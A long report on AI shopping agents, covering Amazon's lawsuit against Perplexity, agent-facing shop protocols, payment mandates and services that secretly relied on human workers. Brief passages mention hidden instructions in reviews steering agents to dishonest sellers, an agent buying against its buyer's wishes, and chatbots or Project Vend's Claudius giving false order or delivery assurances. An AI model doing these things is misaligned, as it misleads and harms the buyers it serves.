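Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

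Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. In a passage of the complaint quoted by the technology blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon wrote that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer" and that criminals could hijack it to steal customers' data. The security concern has some basis, because hidden instructions often manipulated shopping agents in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

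Both companies also had money at stake. According to PPC Land, Perplexity argued that Amazon would rather show customers advertisements than let them buy efficiently. Amazon had its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys products from other companies' websites. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors in October 2025 that Amazon was discussing possible partnerships with outside companies that make agents.

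On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. The court considered a customer's permission insufficient because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access. The judge also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through that access, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

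A Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction on 4 August. The main law in the case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges first had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out their reasoning. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. The user's computer then carries out those instructions. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user accesses the store with Perplexity's help.

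The judges also ruled that the assistant is not the one who gains access, writing that however advanced it is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the court worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

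The reasoning depends on how Comet works. Cooley notes that the result could differ for a company that has more control over its agent, or whose servers contact the shop directly. A developer that runs its agent's browser on its own servers would therefore have a weaker case than Comet's developer, even if the agent clicked the same buttons and looked much the same to someone buying batteries.

The court also did not order Amazon to admit agents. In a footnote, it left the company free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now pursue them. He also recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. Amazon might similarly succeed against Perplexity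 on grounds other than hacking. Goldman sees a drawback to either outcome, because contracts that restrict access can trap people who never read them, but Amazon had clearly said it did not want these visitors.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling had lifted only a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case.

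### Amazon and Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant Muse from its store on the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, the month Muse launched, and did not need a court order to do so. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

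According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and bypasses the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which stay in secure storage. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

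The comparison fits Amazon's view that the agent is a separate business. It fits less well with the Ninth Circuit's view of Comet as the user's tool, though that ruling concerned a different product and addressed only the anti-hacking laws. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) states in its headline that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

The block is not evidence that Meta's Muse shops badly. Two months later, an agent running on Muse tied for first place in Visa's shopping test. But that ranking would not have helped a buyer who wanted the agent to order AAA batteries from Amazon while the block lasted.

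### Commands that shops publish for agents

By contrast, Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, announced on 5 August 2026 in *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) that agents could now call commands on all shops built with Liquid, its standard template language. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page register these commands, called tools, with the browser. It applies the idea of the Model Context Protocol to the page the shopper has open, so an agent there does not have to click. For now, WebMCP works only in trials in browsers based on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome.

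Shopify's *WebMCP tools* describes the commands. A battery order at an imaginary Shopify shop might use them like this.

| Step | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_catalog` | The agent receives matching products with prices and availability |
| 2 | `get_product` | It sees the pack sizes, their prices and which are in stock |
| 3 | `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` | It can look up the shop's shipping policy |
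| 4 | `update_cart` | The chosen pack goes into the basket |
| 5 | `get_cart` | The agent checks the item, quantity and total |
| 6 | `proceed_to_checkout` | The checkout page opens and may register tools of its own |
| 7 | Checkout tools | The agent fills in the remaining details, or the buyer does so if the shop offers no such tools |

All this happens in the shopper's own browser tab, so they can see the pack being added to the basket. If a request is ambiguous, `update_cart` returns a list of options and leaves the basket unchanged, whereas an ordinary "Add to basket" button doesn't alert the agent to the ambiguity.

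At first, these tools could take the shopper only as far as the checkout page. On 28 September, Shopify opened the checkout itself, including its Shop Pay payment service, to agents in the browser, according to *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur* (Loupia, 2026). The user still gives the final confirmation.

An agent can also buy without opening the shop's pages. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Shopify developed with Google, is an open standard for communication between agents and shops. The Keyword, a news site, lists Walmart, Target, Mastercard and Visa among UCP's backers. To place an order, the agent first reads a public profile at a fixed address on the shop's website to find out which version and functions the shop supports, according to Shopify's guidance for developers. The agent then creates a checkout session for the chosen goods and adds the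 buyer's details, according to Shopify's *Complete checkout*. The shop's software returns the state of the order after each step, and the agent completes the purchase once nothing is missing.

The shop can also require the buyer to step in. In a sample reply that Shopify gives developers, the checkout has the status `requires_escalation`, with notes that the buyer must supply information and review the order. An agent that stops there has followed the protocol, although the order is incomplete.

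WebMCP and UCP can work together. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* explains that its browser tools for checkout and its server version both follow UCP. Shopify recommends the server version, where the agent runs the session from its own server and doesn't need the buyer's browser. This arrangement resembles the direct communication that might have lost Perplexity its case, but here the shop has published the commands for agents to use.

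Few shops outside Shopify had published a UCP profile by autumn 2026. *Get In, Decide, Prove* found one on 28 of the 429 sites where the researchers could check, and 21 of those 28 profiles referred to shops on a single commerce platform. Publishing a file for AI systems also doesn't guarantee that a site will let them in. Twelve sites published llms.txt, a guide to the site for language models, but neither declared profile could read their home pages.

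### Whether such an order counts

An agent that buys the batteries with `update_cart` doesn't have to find a small button or close a pop-up. A sceptic can reasonably object that Shopify's engineers did this part of the work, since they decided which actions exist, described each one, and wrote the check that catches an ambiguous request. Alexa's orders also ran on prepared commands, and they are not evidence of what language models can do.

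The sceptic can add that people do not need special commands, and that a person who can order from one website can usually order from another, even if it does not support WebMCP. An agent that depended on UCP could not have used more than 90 percent of the sites in the survey. On this view, only tests on sites built for people can show whether an agent can take over a person's errands.

However, a shop's website is also an interface designed for its users, with pictures and large buttons because people have eyes and hands. A blind customer who orders with a screen reader, or someone who orders by phone, has still bought the batteries. End-to-end completion depends on whether the right pack arrives, and the buyer has little reason to care whether the agent clicked buttons to order it.

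The published commands also leave much of the hard part to the model, which must still choose AAA over AA and notice that delivery takes until Monday. Agents with structured calls still picked wrong variants in the experiment by Steiner and colleagues. The comparison with Alexa is weaker than it looks, because Alexa's programmers had to foresee the customer's phrase, whereas a language model uses each tool's description to choose one that suits a request nobody foresaw.

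This second view is stronger for the 2022 dispute. Marcus's doubt explicitly covered API calls, so an order that a model places through an API counts directly against it, and it would be odd to require the model to click instead. But a claim that agents can shop wherever their owners can needs evidence from ordinary websites, including how often they refuse agents. Success through WebMCP at a Shopify shop doesn't provide that evidence. Nor does Amazon's block on Muse show that Muse cannot use a website.

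The interface can also limit what an agent can demonstrate. The food-ordering service storekit offers WebMCP tools that let an agent look through a menu and fill the basket, but not open or complete the checkout. With only those tools, the customer would still have to pay, however capable the agent was.

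## Payment, permission and the final click

Paying is mechanically the easiest step of the battery order. If the buyer has saved a card at the shop, the agent only has to click "Place order". But it could also order the wrong batteries, or an unrelated item such as a television. Payment companies have therefore concentrated on limiting what an agent can spend and on recording what the buyer allowed.

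### Three ways to pay

With a stored card, the agent works in a browser where the buyer has logged in to the shop or the browser fills in the card details. The agent does not need to see the card number. The shop receives what looks like an ordinary order, and only the card's limit stops the agent from overspending.

A payment token is a number that stands in for the card number. The company that issues it can restrict it to one shop, a maximum amount or a short period, which makes it much less useful to a thief. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Google works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on tokens for purchases by Gemini, its AI assistant. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025, a payment company issues a token for one shop and a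 maximum amount, and ChatGPT passes it to the shop with the order.

A mandate is a record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digitally signed mandates, which can accompany the token used to make the payment.

These methods catch different errors, as the battery order shows.

| What goes wrong | Card saved at the shop | Token for this shop, up to $15 | Signed mandate for one AAA pack, up to $15, by Friday |
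|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to spend $40 | The payment goes through | The payment fails | The order breaks the mandate |
| It buys AA batteries for $11 | The payment goes through | The payment goes through | The order breaks the mandate, if someone compares the two |
| It buys a poor AAA pack for $14 | The payment goes through | The payment goes through | The order fits the mandate |

### The battery order under a mandate

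AP2's original design, from September 2025, has three kinds of mandate. The first records the buyer's instruction. Suppose the buyer asks for batteries. The agent turns the request into a short structured text: one pack of AAA batteries, at most $15 in total, delivery by Friday. The buyer reads and approves the text on their phone, which signs it with a secret key stored there. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has since changed $15 to $50.

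The second mandate covers the basket. The shop signs a statement that it will supply one AAA 20-pack for $14.48, arriving on Thursday. If the buyer is present, they check the basket and sign it too. If they are away, the agent can go ahead because the basket falls within the instruction they signed earlier. A third mandate, for the card network and the buyer's bank, records that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

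In *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), Google writes that tamper-proof mandates "ensure the agent is always acting on your behalf", which is too strong. A signature proves that a particular key signed a particular text and that nobody has altered it since, but the buyer may not have read it. If the agent wrote "AA" when the buyer needed a different size of battery, and the buyer approved it in a hurry, the mandate would still be valid.

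A valid mandate also does not show that the agent chose well. In *Agentic Commerce World*, the agent that bought the cheaper of two suitable products against its buyer's wishes had permission to buy either. A hidden instruction in a product review could steer an agent to a dishonest seller's AAA pack at $14.99, and the order would still satisfy every condition the buyer had signed. A signature given before payment cannot show that the parcel arrived.

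The record is more useful after something has gone wrong. If the buyer wants to return the batteries, both they and the shop can check it. PPC Land's *googles universal cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop* reports that Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced in March 2026 and compatible with AP2, addresses whether the consumer authorised the transaction as they intended.

### ChatGPT's Instant Checkout

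OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025. A ChatGPT user could ask for a product, pick one of the recommendations, confirm the shipping details and pay without leaving the chat. The shop then handled delivery, returns and customer support. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was among the first to join, with millions of items, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

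OpenAI gave it up six months later. In a post on 24 March 2026, the company wrote that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", and that merchants would use their own checkouts while ChatGPT would mainly help people find products. Earlier that month, the technology news site The Information had reported another reason, citing a person familiar with the project who said OpenAI's staff had realised people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

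The sales figures support that account. Etsy did not see many orders, though ChatGPT's recommendations did send visitors to its site. Walmart's shoppers were a third as likely to buy products sold inside ChatGPT as those that required clicking through to Walmart's website.

Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive who reported this, blamed having to pay for every item separately. Customers feared they would get five boxes when they wanted one, and they often had other things in their Walmart cart already. Other retailers missed features that their own shops had. One executive at a large specialty chain told Modern Retail in October 2025 that the service needed real-time stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and in-store collection, among other things, before it would be ready.

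A better language model would not have fixed any of this. The person chose the product and confirmed the purchase, and ordinary software passed the order to the shop, so the model did not have to navigate a checkout page. Both groups of Walmart's shoppers had also come through ChatGPT, so poor recommendations alone would not easily explain why one group bought so much less. However, the comparison was not an experiment, and the limited selection of products that Walmart sold inside the chat may have been harder to sell. Conversion rates also depend on how many people decide not to buy, so measuring the model's ability would require counting orders that went wrong instead.

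Retailers had their own reasons to want the checkout back. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a shop that lets someone else handle the sale can no longer show customers its other products and only replenishes what they have run out of. That is a loss for the shop, but replenishment is all that someone who needs AAA batteries wants.

Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* reports that the clothing company Gap still chose to sell directly inside Gemini in the week of OpenAI's announcement. But demand remained tiny where agents could order. Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, writes that Uber told investors that third-party AI agents had booked four rides and placed about 500 food orders in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million rides and orders, or fewer than two in a million. Without the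 number of attempts, we can't tell how often agents failed.

### What the person approved, and when

Several products and trials appear to let an agent buy without its owner. In most of them a person still approved the particular purchase.

| System | Approved in advance | Approved at the time of purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 to March 2026 | Nothing specific to the order | The product, shipping details and payment |
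| Google's "Buy for me", from November 2025 | An item and a target price | The purchase and shipping details |
| Gemini's task mode, November 2026 | A spending cap, if the user sets one | The click on "Buy" |
| AP2's "Human Not Present" payments, from May 2026 | The instruction and its limits | Nothing |
| UK pizza trial, November 2026 | Spending limits at the bank | The order, in the chat |

Google's "Buy for me" places an order only after the user approves it, though it sounds the most independent of these. Srinivasan (2025), in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, explains that the user picks an item, including its size and colour, and sets the amount they want to spend. When the price falls far enough, Google sends a notification. According to Google's instructions, the user then sees a page with the product, merchant, address, payment method and new price, and taps "Buy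 for me with GPay". The agent then places the order on the merchant's site.

The agent then buys only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed. Suppose a buyer sets a target of $15 for a $17.99 pack of batteries, Google asks whether to buy when the price drops to $14.20, and the buyer confirms. If the total rises to $14.60 before the agent pays, the purchase fails, even though $14.60 is still below the target. According to Google's help page, the feature works only with selected US merchants and doesn't support promo codes or loyalty rewards, two of the things the retail executive had found missing from Instant Checkout.

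Gemini's task mode goes further because the model does more of the shopping. In an example from Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked about wattage and colour, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay. The user can set a hard spending cap first. Newsroom America reports that Gemini is still designed to pause and ask before clicking "Buy", and that Woodward acknowledged "we haven't eliminated all" of its mistakes. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a Google Wallet page where users can look over their purchases afterwards.

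AP2 no longer requires a person at that moment. Version 0.2 added a mode called "Human Not Present", in which an agent buys on instructions its user authorised earlier, according to PPC Land. The battery buyer could sign the instruction on Tuesday and do nothing more until the parcel arrived. The mode shows that the payment system can accept such an order, but it isn't evidence that many people have placed one.

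Software also pays other software without a person clicking to approve it. Working with the data company Artemis, Visa counted 109.6 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026 on x402, a protocol for small automatic payments. They came to about $15 million, or 14 cents each on average. Such payments typically buy API access or computing time, and approving each one by hand would be impractical. Orders for household goods differ because each involves a choice that the buyer may dislike.

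### Nine small pizzas

On 27 November 2026, the London payments company TrueLayer announced that an AI agent had bought nine mini margherita pizzas from the restaurant chain Papa Johns, paying straight from a customer's bank account without a card. The trial took place in the Supercharged Sandbox, a testing programme of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. It involved a real shop and a real payment, unlike the sandboxes in which researchers test shopping agents.

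The customer first linked a bank account to their Papa Johns account and set spending limits with the bank. Dina (2026) explains in *Papa John’s AI agent pays from a bank account* that the order used a variable recurring payment, which lets a company take different amounts under one approval. The bank declines any request above the limits. The agent never sees the customer's password, and the customer can cancel the arrangement at any time.

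According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Agent Just Bought Nine Pizzas With No Card*, a group of people described the event and any limits on what they could eat, and the agent proposed which pizzas to get and how many. They chose nine margheritas and confirmed the order, and the agent then requested the money. Faisal also writes that the customer approves each payment in the banking app, whereas TrueLayer says the customer sets up the mandate once and the bank checks every payment after that. On either account, people had approved this particular order before the agent paid for it.

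The bank's mandate is narrower than AP2's. It limits how much money can leave the account but doesn't specify the goods, so the bank would also have paid for nine pizzas with the wrong topping.

The agent also belonged to Papa Johns. Neely regards it as a sales channel, not an assistant that works for the buyer. It did not have to compare restaurants or get past a shop's defences, and it had no reason to point out that the pizzas were cheaper elsewhere. The trial is therefore good evidence that an agent can start a bank payment within limits, but almost none that a customer's own agent could do the shopping.

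### Whether a confirmation defeats autonomy

A required tap reduces autonomy, but how much this matters depends on what the person does when the agent asks.

A person who approves looks at the basket and answers yes or no, while a person who repairs changes it, for example by replacing AA batteries with AAA or correcting the address. Suppose an agent prepares 100 battery orders, 90 of them correct, and the buyer notices eight of the ten faulty ones.

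| What the buyer does at the last step | Right orders | Wrong orders | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent buys at once | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Approves or refuses | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Repairs the faulty baskets they notice | 98 | 2 | 0 |

Approval prevents some bad purchases but cannot correct a wrong basket. The agent got the 90 correct orders right whether or not somebody approved them at the end. In the last row, the buyer helped correct eight of the 98 correct orders, so counting those eight as the agent's successes would be misleading. A test that involves a human therefore needs to record what that person changed, as well as whether the order went through.

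An agent that has filled the basket correctly may stop as a safeguard, because its developer requires permission to pay, or because it can't work the payment form. The two look the same from outside. Rijo (2026) notes in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that, by Google's own account, Gemini sometimes hands the final click back to the user, but this alone doesn't show why it stopped. One way to find out is to replace the person with a program that always says yes, preferably at an imitation shop. If the order then goes through, the agent needed only the person's approval. Many tests of agents stop before payment, so they don't show whether the agent can complete it.

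The claim that current models are generally unable to pay is hard to defend. The agents in Andon Labs' business trial had debit cards and paid for their own advertisements. An agent may still fail at a particular checkout, for instance when a bank sends a one-time code to the owner's phone. But human shoppers need that code too, so needing it doesn't show that an agent is incapable of shopping.

Requiring approval does have drawbacks. Someone who delegates an errand wants to stop thinking about it, but an agent that asks for approval needs them to be available. If the buyer of the batteries is on a plane when the agent asks, the Friday delivery slot may pass. Approval can also become a habit. After 49 correct baskets, few people will read the fiftieth carefully, so approving it takes time and gives them little protection.

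Employees who buy things for a company can place orders even though they often need a manager's signature above a certain amount. The need for a user's confirmation is therefore weak support for the claim that language models can't buy things. It better supports the narrower prediction by the sceptic on LessWrong that nobody would let AI act unsupervised with access to money. A program that has to ask before it replaces its owner's laptop may be a useful product, but it doesn't contradict that prediction, because it is still supervised.

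### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose the agent orders AA batteries for $11. The shop delivers what was ordered, and the bank pays the shop the agent chose. Both can reasonably say they did their part, so if the order was a mistake, only the buyer and the company behind the agent might be responsible.

Visa writes that it isn't obvious who should be responsible for a wrong purchase, or for one caused by a malicious instruction: the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the developer of the model or the merchant. Existing laws were not written for this kind of delegation, and there may be no clear precedents yet. The rules for disputed card payments are also designed for purchases with one clear order that both sides can point to. A battery purchase has such an order, but a chain of agents paying other agents may not.

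In the meantime, companies are deciding who is liable through their own terms, often at the customer's expense. According to Neely, Citi's terms now put the losses on customers who let an outside company's agent into their account, even if a hacker is to blame. Wells Fargo holds customers liable for everything their agent does until they tell the bank that they have revoked its access. Pizza Marketplace's *Papa Johns U.K. completes AI ordering, direct pay pilot* (2026) reports that both banks and JPMorgan Chase have warned customers about the risks of such access. These terms concern access to bank accounts, so they don't settle who is liable when an agent pays with a card token. Google says that people who buy through Gemini keep their cards' purchase protections, but protection against fraud or faulty goods may not cover an agent's poor choice.

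According to Google's help page, users should contact the merchant about a wrong item bought through "Buy for me". For $11 batteries, that will usually mean an ordinary return, if the shop accepts one. The arrangement is harder on the merchant when the agent made the mistake, and on the buyer when the goods can't be returned.

A signed mandate would help to establish who made the error. If the mandate specifies AAA batteries and the basket contains AA, the buyer can show that the agent didn't follow its instructions, but they can't show this if the mandate doesn't give a size. Even then, evidence of a mistake is useful only if some rule or contract obliges somebody to pay for it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes a similar point about AP2, whose records can show what information each party received but don't help a customer whose agent has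 bought something they didn't approve.

The confirmation step also has a disadvantage for the buyer. If the agent wrongly put AA batteries in the basket and the buyer tapped "Buy" without noticing, the record shows that a person saw the order and accepted it. That makes it harder to blame the agent for the mistake.

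## Orders completed by hidden workers, and other imitations

A payment record can show that a buyer approved a pack of AAA batteries and that the shop received the money, but usually not whether a language model or a call-centre worker filled in the checkout form. A message that sounds like a confirmation can also make an order look complete to the buyer when nobody has placed it.

### Why a convincing reply proves little

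The Turing test comes from a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine can pass without changing anything outside the conversation, so Suleyman proposed testing instead whether an AI could make money.

People also tend to give programs too much credit. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the user's sentences into questions. Some users confided in it anyway. The Eliza effect is the tendency to assume that a program understands because its words fit the conversation.

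Suppose a chatbot answers the battery request with "Your order is placed. One AAA 20-pack, $14.48, arriving Thursday." Models learn from text that contains many order confirmations, so this is a likely continuation of a request to buy something, whether or not the harness has sent anything to a shop. The same message could follow a real order, a declined card that the model overlooked, or a chat with no connection to any shop, and better writing wouldn't help the buyer tell which. Claudius, the agent in Project Vend, made this kind of promise when it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person.

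A buyer who is told that a parcel will arrive on Thursday can wait and see whether it does. Its arrival doesn't show whether a hidden worker placed the order, because orders placed by hidden workers also arrive.

### Nate

Nate, a New York start-up, opened its shopping app to the public in July 2020 and charged $1 per transaction. A user who had found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website could open the app and tap "buy". AI would supposedly select the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2025), in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. These steps make up the second half of the battery order, from filling the basket to confirming the purchase.

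Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app could "transact online without human intervention". Prosecutors allege that it completed "effectively zero percent" of orders automatically. Saniger had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. According to the indictment, as quoted in The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025), automation by AI "was always the goal, it was never the reality". Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

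A parallel civil complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) describes an investor's failed attempt to check the technology. Saniger arranged for an employee of a venture capital fund to buy something through the app, and the purchase went through. When the employee then asked how often a human needed to get involved, Saniger replied in February 2020 that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, excluding problems such as declined cards and out-of-stock goods. According to the SEC, people were placing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

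The fund's test purchase was a reasonable way to find out whether Nate could get an order to a shop, but it couldn't show who had placed the order, because software and a contractor would have produced the same parcel. More test purchases would not have helped much. The SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure orders succeeded, and that Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could handle those people's orders promptly.

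Speed would have been a better clue. Saniger told another investor that the average order took ten seconds to process, but The Information's *‘AI’ Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* (2022) reported that workers sometimes placed orders hours after customers tapped the button. An investor could have sent in several hundred orders at once from unfamiliar accounts. Software can handle those orders in parallel, but a call centre has to work through them one by one.

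In October 2021, a natural disaster in the Philippines left Nate with a backlog of purchases. Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup, according to a passage of the indictment quoted by PhilSTAR Life.

That autumn, Nate's engineers also built bots that completed a significant portion of the orders without manual work. The SEC describes them as much less advanced than the AI that Saniger had advertised, because each could handle only websites it had been trained on. Saniger knew of this weakness, and Nate's pitch to early investors had warned that bots crash whenever a shop adds a new product or permanently changes its design. Like Alexa's orders, the orders these bots completed are therefore little evidence of what a language model could do.

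In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty that December and was released on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). No court had ruled on the allegations by June 2026, when *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as in their early stages. The criminal case had a conference scheduled for 5 November. The firm considers the criminal case the first about false claims of AI to head for trial instead of a settlement. Nate closed in January 2023, after The Information's report cast doubt on its technology and another fundraising round failed. Its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

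The charges concern what Saniger told investors. Disclosing the call centre to them might have avoided the fraud, but Nate's orders would have been just as poor evidence that software can shop on its own.

Nate's failure is also some evidence that the task was hard. A well-funded company with its own data scientists worked for about three years on checkout alone, without having to choose the product, and still relied on people and scripts. That fits the low success rates on WebShop in 2022. But Nate is only one company, and it began before developers had language models that could follow instructions well, so its failure can't show how a present-day agent would handle the same checkout form.

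### Facebook M

In August 2015, Facebook began a small public test of M, an assistant inside its Messenger app that booked tickets and ordered food. Facebook disclosed from the start that people were involved, describing M in the launch announcement as "powered by artificial intelligence that's trained and supervised by people" (Fortune, 2015). Competing services called Magic and Operator also used people to make purchases and bookings.

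The announcement did not make clear how much of the work the people did. Facebook later confirmed that they monitored every conversation from start to finish, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant 'M' isn't actually a robot*. The article argued that mixing AI and humans invited users to imagine that machines did more of the work than they did. Facebook told BuzzFeed News, for *Using Parrots To Pull The Curtain Back On Facebook's M*, that the people, whom it called trainers, were all independent contractors. M sometimes brought in other people too. When the BuzzFeed reporter asked for a Minion, a cartoon character, to visit a colleague, M offered to hire someone to turn up in costume for $150 an hour.

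Facebook hoped M would learn enough from this supervision to serve many more users. It closed the service in January 2018, after paying contractors to answer requests around the clock for more than two years, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. In a statement quoted in CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), the company said it had launched M to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant, and would use the results in other AI projects.

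Anyone who read the announcement carefully would have known that M did not work alone, but a satisfied user still could not tell whether software had contributed anything to a particular dinner order. Disclosing that people help makes a service more honest, but its successes become better evidence about the software only if the company also discloses how often people help and with what.

### Google Duplex

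Google's Duplex telephones restaurants to book tables. Leviathan and Matias (2018), of Google, wrote in *Google Duplex* that the system completed most of its tasks without human involvement. If it recognised that it could not finish a task, it alerted a human operator who could. Operators also supervised calls in real time while the system was learning a new type of task.

A year later, journalists from The New York Times tried the service on more than a dozen restaurants and obtained four bookings, three of them made by people. Google told the newspaper that about 25 percent of calls began with a human caller, and that a person stepped in during about 15 percent of the others, according to The Sunday Guardian's *Google’s Duplex uses AI to mimic humans (sometimes)*, a reprint of the report. By those figures, the software handled 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64 percent, of calls alone. The 2018 claim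 about "the majority" of tasks would still have been true, although more than a third of calls involved a person.

If one call in four begins with a human and the calls are independent, at least three out of four bookings will begin with a human only about 5 percent of the time. The journalists' count of human bookings therefore looks a little high given Google's figures, but four bookings is a very small sample, and two were at the same restaurant.

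Google also used people for reasons that had little to do with the software's ability to hold a conversation. It told Android Authority (*Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans*, 2019) that it checked whether the name on the booking looked like a prank, whether the user's phone number came from outside the US, and whether the restaurant was in a hotel. If something seemed wrong, a person took over. Nick Fox, the executive in charge of the assistant, told The New York Times that Google was not aggressively trying to remove people because doing so could make the calls worse for restaurants. So the 64 percent measures how often Google let the software work alone, and the software might have managed some of the remaining calls too.

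The journalists' visits to the restaurants also show that a listener's impression is poor evidence of whether a caller is human or software. At one restaurant, a waiter took a call from a man with an Irish accent and later said it "sounded very real". Google later confirmed that the caller was a person in a call centre. At another, the manager talked to the software, asked it several times for the date and the size of the party, and then asked whether there would be any children. It replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. The manager said, "It's like a real person talking."

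That second call provided a kind of evidence that Nate's demonstrations never did. The journalists watched it at the restaurant, the software spoke throughout, and the restaurant took the booking. Software built around a neural network had completed a real errand more than three years before Marcus's post. However, it was not a large language model, and it could converse only about the few narrow tasks Google had trained it for.

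### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers take goods from a shop without stopping at a till. Cameras and shelf sensors track what each customer takes, and Amazon charges them afterwards. The Information reported that people had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's target of 50, and that the system relied on a team of about 1,000 people in India. The report spread widely in April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from its Fresh supermarkets in the US.

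Amazon called the description inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the system and checked only a small minority of visits, when the software could not confidently determine what had been bought.

The disagreement is partly about how many receipts people checked and partly about what counts as checking. Suppose a customer takes a pack of batteries from a shelf. A worker who labels the video a week later as a training example doesn't affect that customer's bill, but one who identifies the pack before the bill goes out has done part of the sale. Both might sit in the same office and watch the same clip, so counting the workers doesn't show which kind of work they do.

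One way to tell these roles apart is to ask what would happen if all the workers stayed home for a day. If they only label training data, that day's bills go out as usual and the system improves more slowly. If they review sales, bills arrive late or contain more errors. Nate's backlog after the disaster in the Philippines is strong evidence that its workers were completing orders.

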